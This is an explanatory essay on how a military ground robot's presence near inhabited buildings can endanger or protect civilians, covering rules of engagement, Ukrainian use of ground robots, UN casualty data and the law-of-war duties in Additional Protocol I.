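# When a military robot's presence endangers civilians: mission, rules of engagement and machine decisions

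## What decision does the robot face?

Armed forces use robots to carry supplies, retrieve the wounded, clear mines, keep watch and, increasingly, fight. Most of the debate about these machines concerns what they shoot at. A robot can also endanger civilians without firing, because the enemy may lawfully attack it and will do so wherever it is. Presence risk is the added chance that civilians are harmed because of where the robot is, whoever harms them.

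Suppose an observation robot on tracks stands beside a block of flats where 40 people still live. It carries a gun to defend itself. Its job is to watch the approaches and relay warnings of incoming fire so that nearby soldiers and residents can take cover. An enemy drone has just spotted it. The radio link to its commander has failed, but the short-range channel that carries the warnings still works.

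The robot can stay, move or withdraw. If it moves 300 metres to a site farther from the flats, it will see less and so warn of less. If it withdraws, the warnings will stop. The robot "decides" only in the sense that its software, or a default that somebody set long before, selects one of these options. Doing nothing also counts as a selection, because the robot then stays.

The case is invented, but its parts resemble real events. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) cites a Ukrainian corps spokesperson's account of a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun that held a key intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025 while its operator sat some 10 kilometres away. A member of a bomb-disposal team, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recalls that the team regularly lost contact with its robot when buildings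 or ditches blocked the line of sight, and that this was the most common cause of its failed missions.

### Three ways for the residents to come to harm

The robot might fire at the drone and send rounds into the flats. Most of the literature is about this kind of harm, caused by the robot's own weapons. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, an early and influential study for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) concentrated on battlefield and lethal uses because they thought armed robots would be the most contentious. That was reasonable, but it leaves out much of what could go wrong beside the flats.

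The enemy might fire at the robot. If the drone's operator passes on the robot's location, a shell could land 20 metres off target and hurt the people behind the nearest wall. Even a shell that hits the robot could send fragments through nearby windows. The enemy would have fired the shell, and it has its own legal duties towards the residents. Still, if nobody would otherwise have shelled that building, the residents would have been safer with the robot somewhere else.

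The robot can also harm civilians by leaving. If the enemy would have shelled the district anyway, the robot's warnings may be saving lives, and they stop when it withdraws. This harm is easy to overlook because no one can point to a shot that the withdrawal caused. Because of it, a rule to keep military robots away from civilians is not enough.

Each option trades some of these harms against others. Withdrawing ends the danger from the robot's gun. It also ends the danger from attracted fire, though perhaps not at once, because an enemy who saw the robot beside the flats an hour ago may shell the spot without checking that it is still there. But withdrawing leaves the residents with none of the protection they had. Staying keeps the protection and both dangers. Moving 300 metres keeps part of the protection and removes part of the danger, depending on the accuracy and blast of the enemy's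 weapons.

A human crew in the same place would have another reason to leave, because its members do not want to die. The robot's owners feel that pressure much less. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says that losing a ground robot does not mean losing its operator, which is much of the machine's appeal to an army short of people. The residents do not benefit from this, and may even end up living next to a position that soldiers would have given up.

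### Who is at the controls

Under remote control, a person continuously steers the machine and operates its cameras and weapon over a link. Under supervised autonomy, the machine carries out a task on its own while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, the machine operates without a person once it is running. Lin and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world without any external control, once activated, for extended periods and "at least in some areas of operation".

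The same robot can have different levels of autonomy for different jobs. It may drive itself down a road while a person decides on every shot. Calling a robot "autonomous" without naming the job therefore tells a reader little.

The level of autonomy can also change from one minute to the next. If the robot beside the flats is remote-controlled and its link fails, it will do whatever its makers programmed it to do without an operator. If it is supervised, it may carry on unsupervised, which makes it fully autonomous in effect, whether or not anyone judged it fit for that.

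(Lin and colleagues would not even use the word "robot" for a machine that depended entirely on its operator, any more than for a toy car with a remote control. Soldiers and journalists are less strict, and the looser usage is the practical one here, since it takes in most of the machines that armies have in the field.)

### The orders and the law behind them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority that set when, where and how its forces may use force. The standard public reference is the unofficial *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, which Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) wrote for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law. States generally classify the ROE for real operations, so public references matter more here than in most fields.

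Either national authorities approve rules of engagement, or the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations approves them with its members' agreement. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and lower-level commanders may add their own, according to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the 2020 *Operational Law Handbook* for American military lawyers. If commanders make the Secretary's rules stricter, they must report this up the chain of command.

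Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law but not looser. A government may, for example, allow less incidental harm to civilians than the law does. A commander who receives the rules may tighten them further but may not authorise anyone to exceed them.

A commander would send the robot to the block of flats through an operations order. Cole and colleagues are explicit that missions and tasks come through such orders, and that ROE limit how forces carry them out. The commander also states an intent, a short description of the operation's purpose and intended outcome, which lets subordinates act sensibly once the order no longer fits the situation. In the running case, the order might be "watch the approaches from this spot", while the intent is that people get warning in time to take cover. If the robot moved to the site 300 metres away, it could still serve that intent, though less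 well, but it would no longer be obeying the order.

Whether ROE apply to the choice of site depends on which definition is used. The American definition covers the circumstances in which forces start or continue combat with other forces, and a robot that is only standing and watching has not started combat. Cole and colleagues use a wider definition, in which ROE can also govern the "positioning and posturing of forces". Their list of model rules has headings for the geographic and the relative positioning of units. Under this definition, a commander could write a minimum distance from inhabited buildings into the ROE.

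Anyone putting ROE into software will also face a second difference, in how conventions treat actions the ROE don't mention. Under the Sanremo convention, which Cole and colleagues use, a commander has no authority to take such actions except in self-defence. Under the American standing rules, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, to accomplish the mission unless a further measure restricts it or higher authority has reserved the decision. Suppose the observation robot's orders don't mention jamming. Under those same orders, a robot that follows the Sanremo convention may not jam a drone except in self-defence, while a robot that follows the American one probably may.

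ROE are meant for situations such as a failed link. According to the American chapter, one of their purposes is to ensure that commanders in the field follow national policy when they may be unable to reach higher authority. But the people who draft ROE write for officers, who can fill a gap in the rules using their knowledge of the commander's intent.

The law that sets the outer limit is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war. Three of its principles recur in ROE:

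- **Distinction** requires forces to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- **Precaution** requires forces to take constant care, in the conduct of military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects.

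If the robot shoots at the drone, all three apply to the shot. If the enemy shells the robot, they apply to the enemy's attack. The robot is normally a military objective (a person or thing that may lawfully be attacked), and harm to the 40 residents counts as expected civilian harm. The proportionality rule covers only attacks, so it does not directly limit a robot that merely stands beside a building. Precaution still applies to that robot, because the duty of constant care covers military operations in general. The details are in Articles 57 and 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

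### What robots decide for themselves in 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, whose forces ran 31,398 logistics and evacuation missions with ground robots in October 2026 alone, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). How much the robots do on their own varies greatly by function.

By the Ukrainian account, a human still decides whether to open fire. An officer of the 33rd mechanised brigade with the callsign Afghan told BBC News in March 2026, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished, that ground robots can move, observe and detect the enemy on their own but that the operator decides whether to shoot. Afghan said a robot might otherwise pick out the wrong person or attack a civilian. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, went further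 in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, saying that the operator controls the platform, monitors it and makes the key decisions throughout the mission. Ukrainian officials have an interest in sounding restrained, but the RAND commentary, written by an outside observer, also describes operators steering most of these machines over a constant link.

Software helps the operator find the enemy. The Lowy Institute reports that the Ukrainian company DevDroid has fitted its robots with an AI-assisted system that uses several cameras, some of them thermal, to help operators notice people and movement at longer range. The operator then judges what the software has detected.

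Of the robot's tasks, driving is changing fastest. In April 2026 the RAND commentary still treated self-driving as largely beyond fielded ground robots. In late October the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard reported a supply run in which a robot drove itself for 93% of a 20-kilometre route and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* (2026) explains that a separate robot first travels the route and scans it with laser pulses to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot then follows the model, while its cameras detect the road, its edges and any obstacles. The operator can correct the route or set the speed, which makes this a nearly textbook case of supervised autonomy. A battalion commander in the regiment compared the operator's new role to that of a dispatcher who will one day look after several robots at once.

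The Lava run was also a single mission over ground that another machine had already mapped, and the unit that reported it had helped test the system. A month earlier, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, had predicted that Ukraine would probably solve full autonomy for ground robots at scale. Noone (2026) quotes the prediction in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* but cautions that it may take some time, since even the latest machine-vision systems struggle on the churned-up terrain between the front lines. The Lava run is good evidence that a fielded robot can steer itself between two points, but people still chose the points and the reason for going.

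That leaves the decision in the running case, whether to stay at a post or leave it once the link is gone. Fielded robots barely make this decision at all. Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* quotes a Ukrainian communications specialist known as Flash, who says that a ground robot that loses its control channel either stops or goes out of control. A typical machine of 2026 would therefore probably stay beside the flats without anyone having weighed whether it should.

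The alternatives under development are not obviously better for the residents. DevDroid told the BBC that it was working on a system to bring its robots back when they lose contact with the operator. A simple return rule would withdraw the robot every time, whether there were 40 people next door or none, and whether or not they depended on the warnings. The Lava regiment says that its robot can keep working through an unstable link (LB.ua, *Військові полку Лава вперше провели успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту*, 2026), so Lava's software might also make the 300-metre move feasible, at least over mapped ground. In describing these systems, neither the regiment nor DevDroid mentioned people living nearby as a reason for a robot to go or stay.

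## How can a robot's presence endanger civilians, or protect them?

### The robot draws fire

Enemy fire at the robot can harm the residents of the flats only if the enemy notices the robot, thinks it worth a munition, and fires something whose blast or fragments reach the building while people are inside. Reports from Ukraine show enemies finding and attacking ground robots. They don't include a clear case in which a shot at a ground robot hurt a civilian, so the risk to residents is an inference from what similar weapons do around soldiers, vehicles and aircraft.

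Ground robots are slower and easier to see than small quadcopter drones, according to Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*, and most last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy finds and destroys them. Brad Curran, a defence-industry analyst, says in Sally Cole's *As military robots gain traction, ethical-use guidelines emerge* (2019) that robots' tracks are also inherently noisy and that the noise will "draw attention that can get you killed".

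A ground robot is harder to spot than a crewed vehicle, though. Menichuk, whom Kyiv Post interviewed on a visit to a Ukrainian ground-robot unit, says that the robots raise less dust than a car or an armoured carrier, look smaller from above and are easier to camouflage. Their electric motors are also quieter than combustion engines. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, likewise calls ground robots far harder to spot than trucks or cars. Residents are therefore probably safer near a robot than near a truck, but safest with neither nearby.

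The enemy's decision to shoot at a robot depends on what it thinks the robot is for. Russian drone operators may send swarms against a ground robot they believe is particularly important, according to StrategyPage's *Logistics* (2025). Murdoch's *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (2026) reports that robots carrying wounded Ukrainian troops have come under intense fire from drones and artillery. An enemy that worked out what the robot beside the flats was relaying would have good reason to destroy it.

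The danger to people living near a robot depends heavily on the weapon used against it. Most of the drones that hunt robots are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers by live video. In *Deadly Drones* (2025), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine describes strikes by such short-range drones as very precise and contained, with operators able to drop a charge through the windscreen of a moving car. Such a strike might wreck the robot and only break windows in nearby flats. An artillery shell could do much more harm, as could a hit on a robot carrying explosives. In one Ukrainian assault described in *Killer robots*, each machine carried 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of explosives.

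The closest physical evidence of what wreckage does to homes comes from aircraft. The Filipino Times' *Woman and child sustain minor injuries* (2026) reports that debris from an intercepted drone struck the facade of a tower in Abu Dhabi on 1 March 2026 and slightly injured a woman and her child. Kurdistan24's *Drone Debris Strikes Homes in Erbil After Nighttime Interceptions* reports that a downed drone made a large hole in a living-room ceiling in Erbil, in northern Iraq, on a night when defenders intercepted more than 20, but it gives no casualties. A ground robot would not fall onto a home, but the two cases show that destroying a machine near homes can harm people who were not targets.

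How much danger a robot adds for civilians depends on what the enemy is already shooting at. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine built the ground drone playbook. Russia copied it*, a brigade's communications officer says that every car near Vovchansk, in north-eastern Ukraine, is a target. A robot may add little danger where the enemy already fires at anything that moves, but it could account for nearly all of the danger beside a building that the enemy has so far left alone.

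### What the casualty counts measure

No public dataset isolates the harm that a robot's presence causes. The best figures come from UN monitors, who count civilian casualties by the type of weapon that caused them.

For *Deadly Drones*, the monitors visited frontline towns, interviewed survivors, witnesses, medical staff and officials, and reviewed more than 100 videos from Russian FPV drones in the Kherson region. They verified that short-range drones killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between 24 February 2022 and 30 April 2025. Russian attacks on government-held territory caused 89% of these casualties, and more than half of the casualties occurred in the Kherson region.

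Four of the mission's monthly counts show what has happened since the start of 2025. Ukrinform's *In January, drones cause more civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025) and RBC-Ukraine's *UN names deadliest weapon for civilians in Ukraine* (2026) reported the January and March figures. The mission's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High* (2025) and *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reported the August and October figures.

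| Month | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured by short-range drones |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 38 | 223 |
| August 2025 | 58 | 272 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 369 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

Recorded ground robot missions also rose over the same period, from 7,511 in January 2026 to 19,940 in July, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work*. But the war as a whole had become more dangerous for civilians, with casualties from all weapons 63% higher in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, so it would be a mistake to treat the growth in robot missions as a cause of the first trend.

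Many of the dead were also nowhere near anything military. The monitors documented attacks on people feeding dogs, waiting for buses and working in their gardens. WTOP News' *Russia and Ukraine trade drone attacks with 5 killed in each country* (2026) reports that a UN commission concluded in October 2025 that such attacks amounted to crimes against humanity. Drone operators who target civilians do so even when no robot is nearby.

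Measuring presence risk would require records of where the robot stood, what the enemy was aiming at, and how often the enemy struck similar places that had no robot. Even the immediate cause of an injury can be hard to establish. For example, according to UN monitors, whose account was carried in Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026), a drone "or debris from one" crashed in front of a high-rise in Kyiv on 1 December 2026.

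The monitors are more direct about soldiers, judging in *Deadly Drones* that troops who assemble in populated areas or use vehicles that look civilian increase the risk to civilians. This is a reasoned judgement with no figure given, but it is the closest official finding to a statement about presence risk. It applies to robots to the extent that the enemy treats a robot as it would a group of soldiers.

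### Decoys

Sometimes the owner wants the enemy to fire at the robot. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016), written at the US Army Research Laboratory, suggests that a squad of robots might use "sacrificial tactics", accepting more danger to a machine so that a concealed enemy shoots at it and gives away its own position.

Young and Kott were describing a possibility. Armies already use other machines as decoys. UNITED24 Media reports that decoy drones have appeared in Ukraine, along with mock terminals for the Starlink satellite network meant to draw fire away from real communications equipment. Neither example is a documented case of a ground robot serving as a decoy near civilians.

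A decoy turns the usual reasoning about presence risk around. An observation robot's owner would like the enemy to miss it or ignore it, so the owner and the residents want roughly the same thing. A decoy has done its job when the enemy fires, and the better it works, the worse for whoever lives beside it. Put the same decoy in an empty field two kilometres away and it might protect the flats by giving the enemy something else to shoot at. (Placing a decoy among civilians so that they shield it is a separate abuse, which belongs with the tactics of an enemy who knows the robot's rules.)

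### Residents who approach, flee or look suspicious

Civilians sometimes approach military robots. On 5 October 2026 a woman cycling in Ukraine's Sumy region came across a Ukrainian ground robot that had got stuck during combat operations, and she helped free it. Two days later the interior ministry reported that another resident had cleared an obstructed path for a robot of the National Guard's Omega detachment. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026) describes both incidents. The 71st Brigade thanked the cyclist but urged residents to put their safety first and stay out of combat areas.

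Unlike a crewed vehicle, a robot that gets stuck has no soldiers on board to dig it out. Its operator may be kilometres away, so the nearest help is a sympathetic passer-by. This mechanism is well documented, though nobody was injured in either incident.

Civilians who help a robot may also face reprisals. The enemy might see a resident assisting it and strike at once, or take the town and look for collaborators. The New Voice of Ukraine mentions no reprisal against either resident, so for robots this risk remains an inference. It is more plausible because the ministry released a video of the resident clearing the path. Someone in the flats might come under suspicion for less, such as charging the robot's battery or appearing beside it in drone footage.

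Other people will run from a robot out of fear. Before a Ukrainian unit sent a robot to collect a 77-year-old woman near Lyman on 25 April 2026, it covered the machine with a blanket and painted an invitation on it to climb aboard. The unit wanted to avoid frightening her, according to Censor.NET's *Evacuation under fire*. The soldiers evidently expected a civilian in a combat zone to fear an approaching machine. Anyone who runs from the flats when the observation robot starts its motor could end up in the open, where drones can see them, and the robot might also flag them as suspicious.

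The robot, or the person watching its video, can mistake a resident for a fighter. The evidence on such errors comes from aerial drones. About two-thirds of the civilians whom short-range drones killed or injured were men, compared with 50–55% for other weapons in the Kherson region, and *Deadly Drones* suggests that operators may have assumed that men were soldiers. Another explanation is that men were more often outdoors or in cars, where drone operators look for targets. On buses, the drones killed 13 women and five men, which fits this second explanation. Both explanations may be partly right. An unarmed observer can contribute to the same mistake by reporting "two men at the corner" to a unit that then opens fire.

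### What the robot leaves behind

A robot can also endanger people after its mission has ended. If most robots last about a day, some will end as wrecks, and a wreck on a narrow road can block an ambulance or the only way out of a village. Robots also lay obstacles on purpose. TechRadar reports that Ukraine's 16th Separate Support Brigade uses a wheeled robot to unroll barrier wire across open ground. Wire meant to stop infantry also stops residents, though no report describes civilians trapped by a wreck or by a robot's wire.

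Explosives left behind are the greater danger, and the documented casualties again come from aircraft. The UN monitors' report *Deadly Drones* records that a mine scattered by a drone killed two men and a woman in a residential yard in the Kharkiv region on 9 March 2025. In two separate cases in May 2025, unexploded drone parts killed one man and injured a father and daughter while people were inspecting the remains or trying to remove them. A ground robot that broke down with 30 kilograms of explosives aboard would also tempt residents to inspect it, and its charge would be much bigger.

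A robot could collide with civilians, especially if it loses its link and keeps driving. The reports of robot missions in inhabited places describe no collisions. But a person was steering or watching the robot in most of those missions, so they provide little evidence about self-driving robots on streets where people still live.

### Fear of the machine overhead or outside

Residents of frontline areas told the UN monitors that they listened for drones whenever they were outdoors and hoped to have time to hide before an operator saw them. The monitors call this a state of hypervigilance. As a result, people farmed and fished less and avoided public places. Some gave up travelling by vehicle, while others waited for cloud, fog or darkness. A 68-year-old man said he pulled at his grey hair to show a drone operator that he was old, then raised his hands, and the operator then dropped a munition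 on him.

Interviews like these are good evidence of how people behave and what they fear, but they don't measure how many residents have an anxiety disorder. They also can't separate fear of being watched from fear of being attacked, because the drones did both. An unarmed robot belonging to the residents' own side might frighten them less, but they might still fear what it attracts. That fear would be reasonable, given the evidence about evacuation robots.

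Residents of the flats cannot easily tell that the robot outside carries a gun only for self-defence. Even if it never fires, they may keep children indoors or stop using the entrance its camera faces. A count of deaths and injuries would not include these effects.

### Evacuation

The best-documented way ground robots protect civilians is by evacuating them. Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) reports that in the Lyman operation, the army considered a conventional ground evacuation impossible because there were so many Russian drones in the air. A robot carried a 77-year-old while drones escorted three other civilians to a pick-up point on foot. The operation took around four hours.

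Other units have also evacuated civilians with ground robots. The K-2 brigade brought a woman out of the village of Mykolaivka along a route that several crews watched in real time (Censor.NET, *Soldiers used ground robot to evacuate resident of Mykolaivka from under shelling*). Near Lyman, another regiment moved four elderly people, one of them injured, by ground robot and then by boat (Online.ua, *Ukrainian Armed Forces fighters evacuated four people in Donetsk region*). *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* (Mukhina, September 2026) describes how K-2 used a robot that usually hauls ammunition to carry civilians whom an FPV drone had wounded in their house. Soldiers walked the entire route with the robot, so using it did not keep them out of danger.

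Nearly all of these accounts come from the units that carried out the rescues, and armies rarely publicise failed rescues. The accounts show that a robot can bring civilians out when an ordinary vehicle can't, but they don't include a success rate or the total number of civilians moved.

Passengers also share the robot's risk of being attacked. Defense News points out that the same type of robot, sometimes the same machine, may carry ammunition and civilians within one week. An enemy pilot cannot be sure which it is carrying. Soldiers who ride on robots keep ponchos or tarpaulins at hand and lie still under them to fool drone operators, according to StrategyPage. Clear medical markings might not protect passengers, since UN monitors counted at least 29 drone attacks on ambulances and emergency crews in government-held areas.

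### Warning, deterrence and taking a soldier's place

The observation robot's main benefit to the residents is warning, but the evidence for this is indirect. Robots can carry the necessary sensors. Young and Kott note that engineers had demonstrated gunshot detection from robotic platforms for many years. In Mykolaivka, the crews watching the route looked for threats to one evacuee. People who already listen for drones in the hope of a few seconds' notice would benefit from more. But none of the accounts of robots in Ukraine describes a ground robot passing alerts to a building full of residents or counts the lives saved by such alerts.

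A visible robot may also keep enemy soldiers away. Young and Kott suggest that robots observing an area might deter an enemy from entering it, and may not need weapons to do so. The armed robot that held a Ukrainian position for 45 days gives this some support, although it could shoot, so it defended the position as well as deterring attacks. For the 40 residents, deterrence might keep infantry out of the stairwell, but it wouldn't stop a shell fired from ten kilometres away, and an enemy who can't approach on foot may decide to shell the place instead.

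A robot can also protect residents by replacing a patrol, but only if it draws less fire than the patrol would have. Its smaller size and quieter motor make that plausible. If it draws the same fire, it spares the soldiers but leaves residents at about the same risk. Ukraine's General Staff credits robotic platforms with cutting personnel casualties by up to 30%, according to Defense News, but that claim covers only troops.

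Civilians can also be worse off when robots replace soldiers, since an army that risks no crew may send machines out more often. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026. Those missions can't all have replaced trips that soldiers would otherwise have made. Kirichenko also notes that the robot in the 45-day mission needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. At a post beside inhabited flats, each of those stops would give the enemy another chance to notice a military presence.

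## What does the law of war say about where a military robot may go and stay?

The law of war does not flatly forbid placing a military robot beside a block of flats, but two duties in Additional Protocol I limit where it may go and stay. This 1977 treaty supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Article 57(1) requires constant care for civilians in all military operations. Article 58 applies more directly to the risk created by a robot's presence, because it requires each side to protect civilians from attacks that its own military objectives may attract.

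Both duties fall on people. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, treat it as well established that this law applies to humans and not to machines. The commander who sent the robot, the staff who picked the spot beside the flats, and whoever decided what the robot would do if its link failed therefore owe these duties to the residents.

### Constant care

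Under Article 57(1), "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population, civilians and civilian objects". This is the first paragraph of an article titled "Precautions in attack", and the article's other rules on land warfare all concern attacks: checking the target, choosing the weapon, warning civilians, and calling the attack off. Many readers have therefore read the first paragraph as a preamble with legal force only when combined with one of the specific rules.

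Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, disagrees. He was then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law. He points out that the second paragraph applies to "attacks" but the first to "military operations", which include troop movements, manoeuvres, and deployment or retreat before any combat. He concludes that the first paragraph can create obligations on its own because it covers more. He acknowledges the objection that this takes the article beyond its title, but replies that the paragraph exists to link the general principle of distinction with the detailed precautions. On his reading, the duty of constant care applies to driving the robot to the flats, leaving it there and pulling it out.

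Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, applies the same duty to autonomous machines that take no part in combat, such as supply vehicles. He quotes the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who argue that an autonomous ground vehicle should avoid injuring civilians and that an autonomous aircraft should not crash into civilian objects when it loses its link. The aircraft example is close to the running case because it concerns what a machine does once nobody is steering it.

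In both examples, though, the machine itself does the damage. The wording of Article 57(1) does not settle whether an army fails to "spare" civilians when it draws someone else's fire onto them. Switzerland and the ICRC's *State Expert Meeting on International Humanitarian Law*, a background paper for government experts, offers modest support for the view that it does. One of its questions for states is how they take constant care when defending, for example how they avoid exposing civilians to the effects of attacks. The support is only modest because the organisers say the meeting is not meant to discuss legal interpretation. The broader reading still seems better, because a duty that covers deployment would achieve little if it ignored the main way deployment endangers people nearby.

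The word "constant" also matters for a machine that stays in one place. Jensen cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* on cyber operations, which interprets the word to mean that the duty continues throughout an operation and requires awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. The manual is about computer networks, but it interprets the same words. A site that was acceptable at dawn may no longer be acceptable at noon, because residents have come home or a drone has found the robot.

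Article 57(1) requires constant care but sets no standard for how much care is enough, not even one as loose as "excessive" in the proportionality rule. A court deciding whether a commander took constant care in placing a robot would probably look to the more specific duties in Article 58.

### Keeping military objectives and civilians apart

Article 58 has three parts. "To the maximum extent feasible", the parties to a conflict must:

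- **(a)** endeavour to remove civilians and civilian objects under their control from the vicinity of military objectives;
- **(b)** avoid locating military objectives within or near densely populated areas;
- **(c)** take the other necessary precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control from the dangers of military operations.

Part (b) bears most directly on where a robot may go. It plainly covers barracks and ammunition depots, and Quéguiner holds that it also covers mobile objectives such as troops and weapons supplies. Units should preferably keep away from densely populated areas. If they can't, they must pass through as fast as possible and deploy in the way that least endangers civilians. A supply robot crossing a housing estate can comply by driving on, but an observation robot can't, because its job is to stay in place. A robot can stay in one place for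 weeks, as the armed robot that held a Ukrainian intersection for 45 days did.

A district where forty people remain in one building after most others have left may not count as a "densely populated area". This makes little difference, because parts (a) and (c) apply at any population density. Geoffrey Corn, another lawyer, also warns against reading the phrase as permission to mix military assets with civilians wherever the population is thin (quoted in Jensen, 2017, *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas*).

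Under part (a), the army would move the residents rather than the robot. Quéguiner says this duty applies only when the army cannot keep people safe by other means, and only until the danger has passed, partly because evacuation can itself be traumatic. The law on occupied territory also prohibits forcible transfers. In College of Europe and ICRC's *Urban Warfare*, the proceedings of a 2015 colloquium in Bruges, a participant asked whether to move the military objective out of a city first or evacuate the civilians first. The answer was that doctrine has no fixed preference, but that in practice forces first try to move the fighting and only then try to persuade civilians to leave. That order makes sense for a single tracked robot, because moving it 300 metres is far easier than emptying a building.

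Quéguiner's list of the usual precautions under part (c) includes shelters, civil defence organisations and systems to alert and evacuate the population. The observation robot's warnings make it part of an alert system. Part (c) therefore calls for the robot as a means of protection, while part (b) would keep it away from the flats because it is a military objective, and Article 58 does not rank the two parts.

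The value of the warnings depends on who lives in the flats. Switzerland and the ICRC stress that small children may not understand a warning, people with disabilities may need it in another form, and older people may need longer to act on it. A minute less notice from the 300-metre site is a serious loss if several of the 40 residents need help on the stairs, but it may matter little for residents who can reach the cellar in seconds.

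Customary law binds states through their general practice, whether or not they have signed a treaty. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law restates Article 58 as three rules. Rule 22 is the general duty to take feasible precautions against the effects of attacks, Rule 23 concerns the location of military objectives, and Rule 24 concerns the removal of civilians. In 2000, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also found Articles 57 and 58 to be customary, partly because no state seemed to contest them.

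Marco Sassòli, a University of Geneva professor who spoke at the Bruges colloquium, has serious doubts about a duty to keep military objectives out of populated areas. Many states strongly objected to the idea at the conference that drafted the Protocol. France, Switzerland, Austria, South Korea and Cameroon declared that such a rule must not stop a state from organising its defence as it thinks necessary. Sassòli adds that a state that accepted the duty would have to write it into its peacetime planning laws, because defence ministries and barracks can't be moved once war breaks out. He knows of no planning law that includes it. That argument applies less well to robots, because a state can still decide each day where to park them.

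In civil wars the rules are weaker still. The negotiators of Additional Protocol II, which covers such wars, rejected a provision like Article 58. The ICRC study treats only Rule 22 as firmly established in these wars, and Rules 23 and 24 as arguable. Quéguiner regrets the study's caution.

### Which civilians each article protects

Article 57(1) does not distinguish between one's own civilians and the enemy's. If the observation robot stood behind enemy lines, its commander would owe constant care to the people living there.

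Article 58 is narrower. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, as quoted in Jensen's 2017 article, it concerns what a power must do in its own territory for its own nationals, or in territory under its control. The duty therefore doesn't depend on the civilians' nationality. In one of the scenarios Switzerland and the ICRC put to the experts, State A has captured a city from State B and expects B to attack. State A, now the defender, prepares shelters for B's population and arranges evacuations for those who want to leave.

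It is debatable whether the control requirement applies to the whole article. The words "under their control" appear in parts (a) and (c) but not in part (b), so a lawyer could read part (b) as forbidding an army to park a raiding robot among the enemy's civilians as well as its own. The commentary's general statement supports the opposite reading. Switzerland and the ICRC also treat the degree of control over civilians as relevant to the precautions a party owes.

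The dispute matters most between the front lines, where ground robots do much of their work and the few remaining residents may be under neither army's control. Article 57(1) covers those residents on either reading. The law is simpler for the flats in the running case if the robot's own side holds the district, as the presence of soldiers nearby suggests, because both articles then apply in full.

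### What "feasible" lets a defender decide

Nearly every argument about Article 58 eventually concerns its opening qualification, "to the maximum extent feasible." When they joined the Protocol, several states declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Under the British military manual, commanders deciding how to attack should consider the risks that each option poses to their own troops.

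Sassòli asks whether a defender may use the same definition, and so whether force protection (keeping one's own personnel and equipment from harm) can justify staying close to civilians. He finds several reasons to think it can. A well-drafted treaty should use a word in one sense throughout. The British, Canadian and American delegations gave "feasible" the same meaning in both articles, and the ICRC's commentary on Article 58 refers back to its discussion of Article 57. He adds that, in practice, forcing an army to leave every built-up area would turn its soldiers into "sitting ducks".

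According to Sassòli, whether defending soldiers may take up positions among buildings depends on their intention. They may do so to make themselves harder for the enemy to identify, but not in the hope that the enemy will hold its fire to spare the residents. That would be using human shields, which the law prohibits absolutely.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts something close to Article 58. The 2015 edition of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which Sassòli quotes, advises that parties "should" take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to civilians from enemy attacks. Feasibility depends on humanitarian and military considerations, including whether the precaution would put one's own forces at risk. A 2007 American naval handbook was firmer and gave a party an "affirmative duty" to remove civilians under its control from near likely targets.

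American officials have also stressed the duties of other defenders. The Defense Department's 1992 report on the Gulf War objected to Article 52(3) of the Protocol, which presumes in case of doubt that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. The report argued that this shifts the burden of determining a building's use from the defender, who knows it, to the attacker, who often doesn't, and so encourages defenders to neglect separating civilians from military objectives. This objection, reproduced in the notes to Jensen's 2017 article, implies a demanding standard for American robots when American forces are defending.

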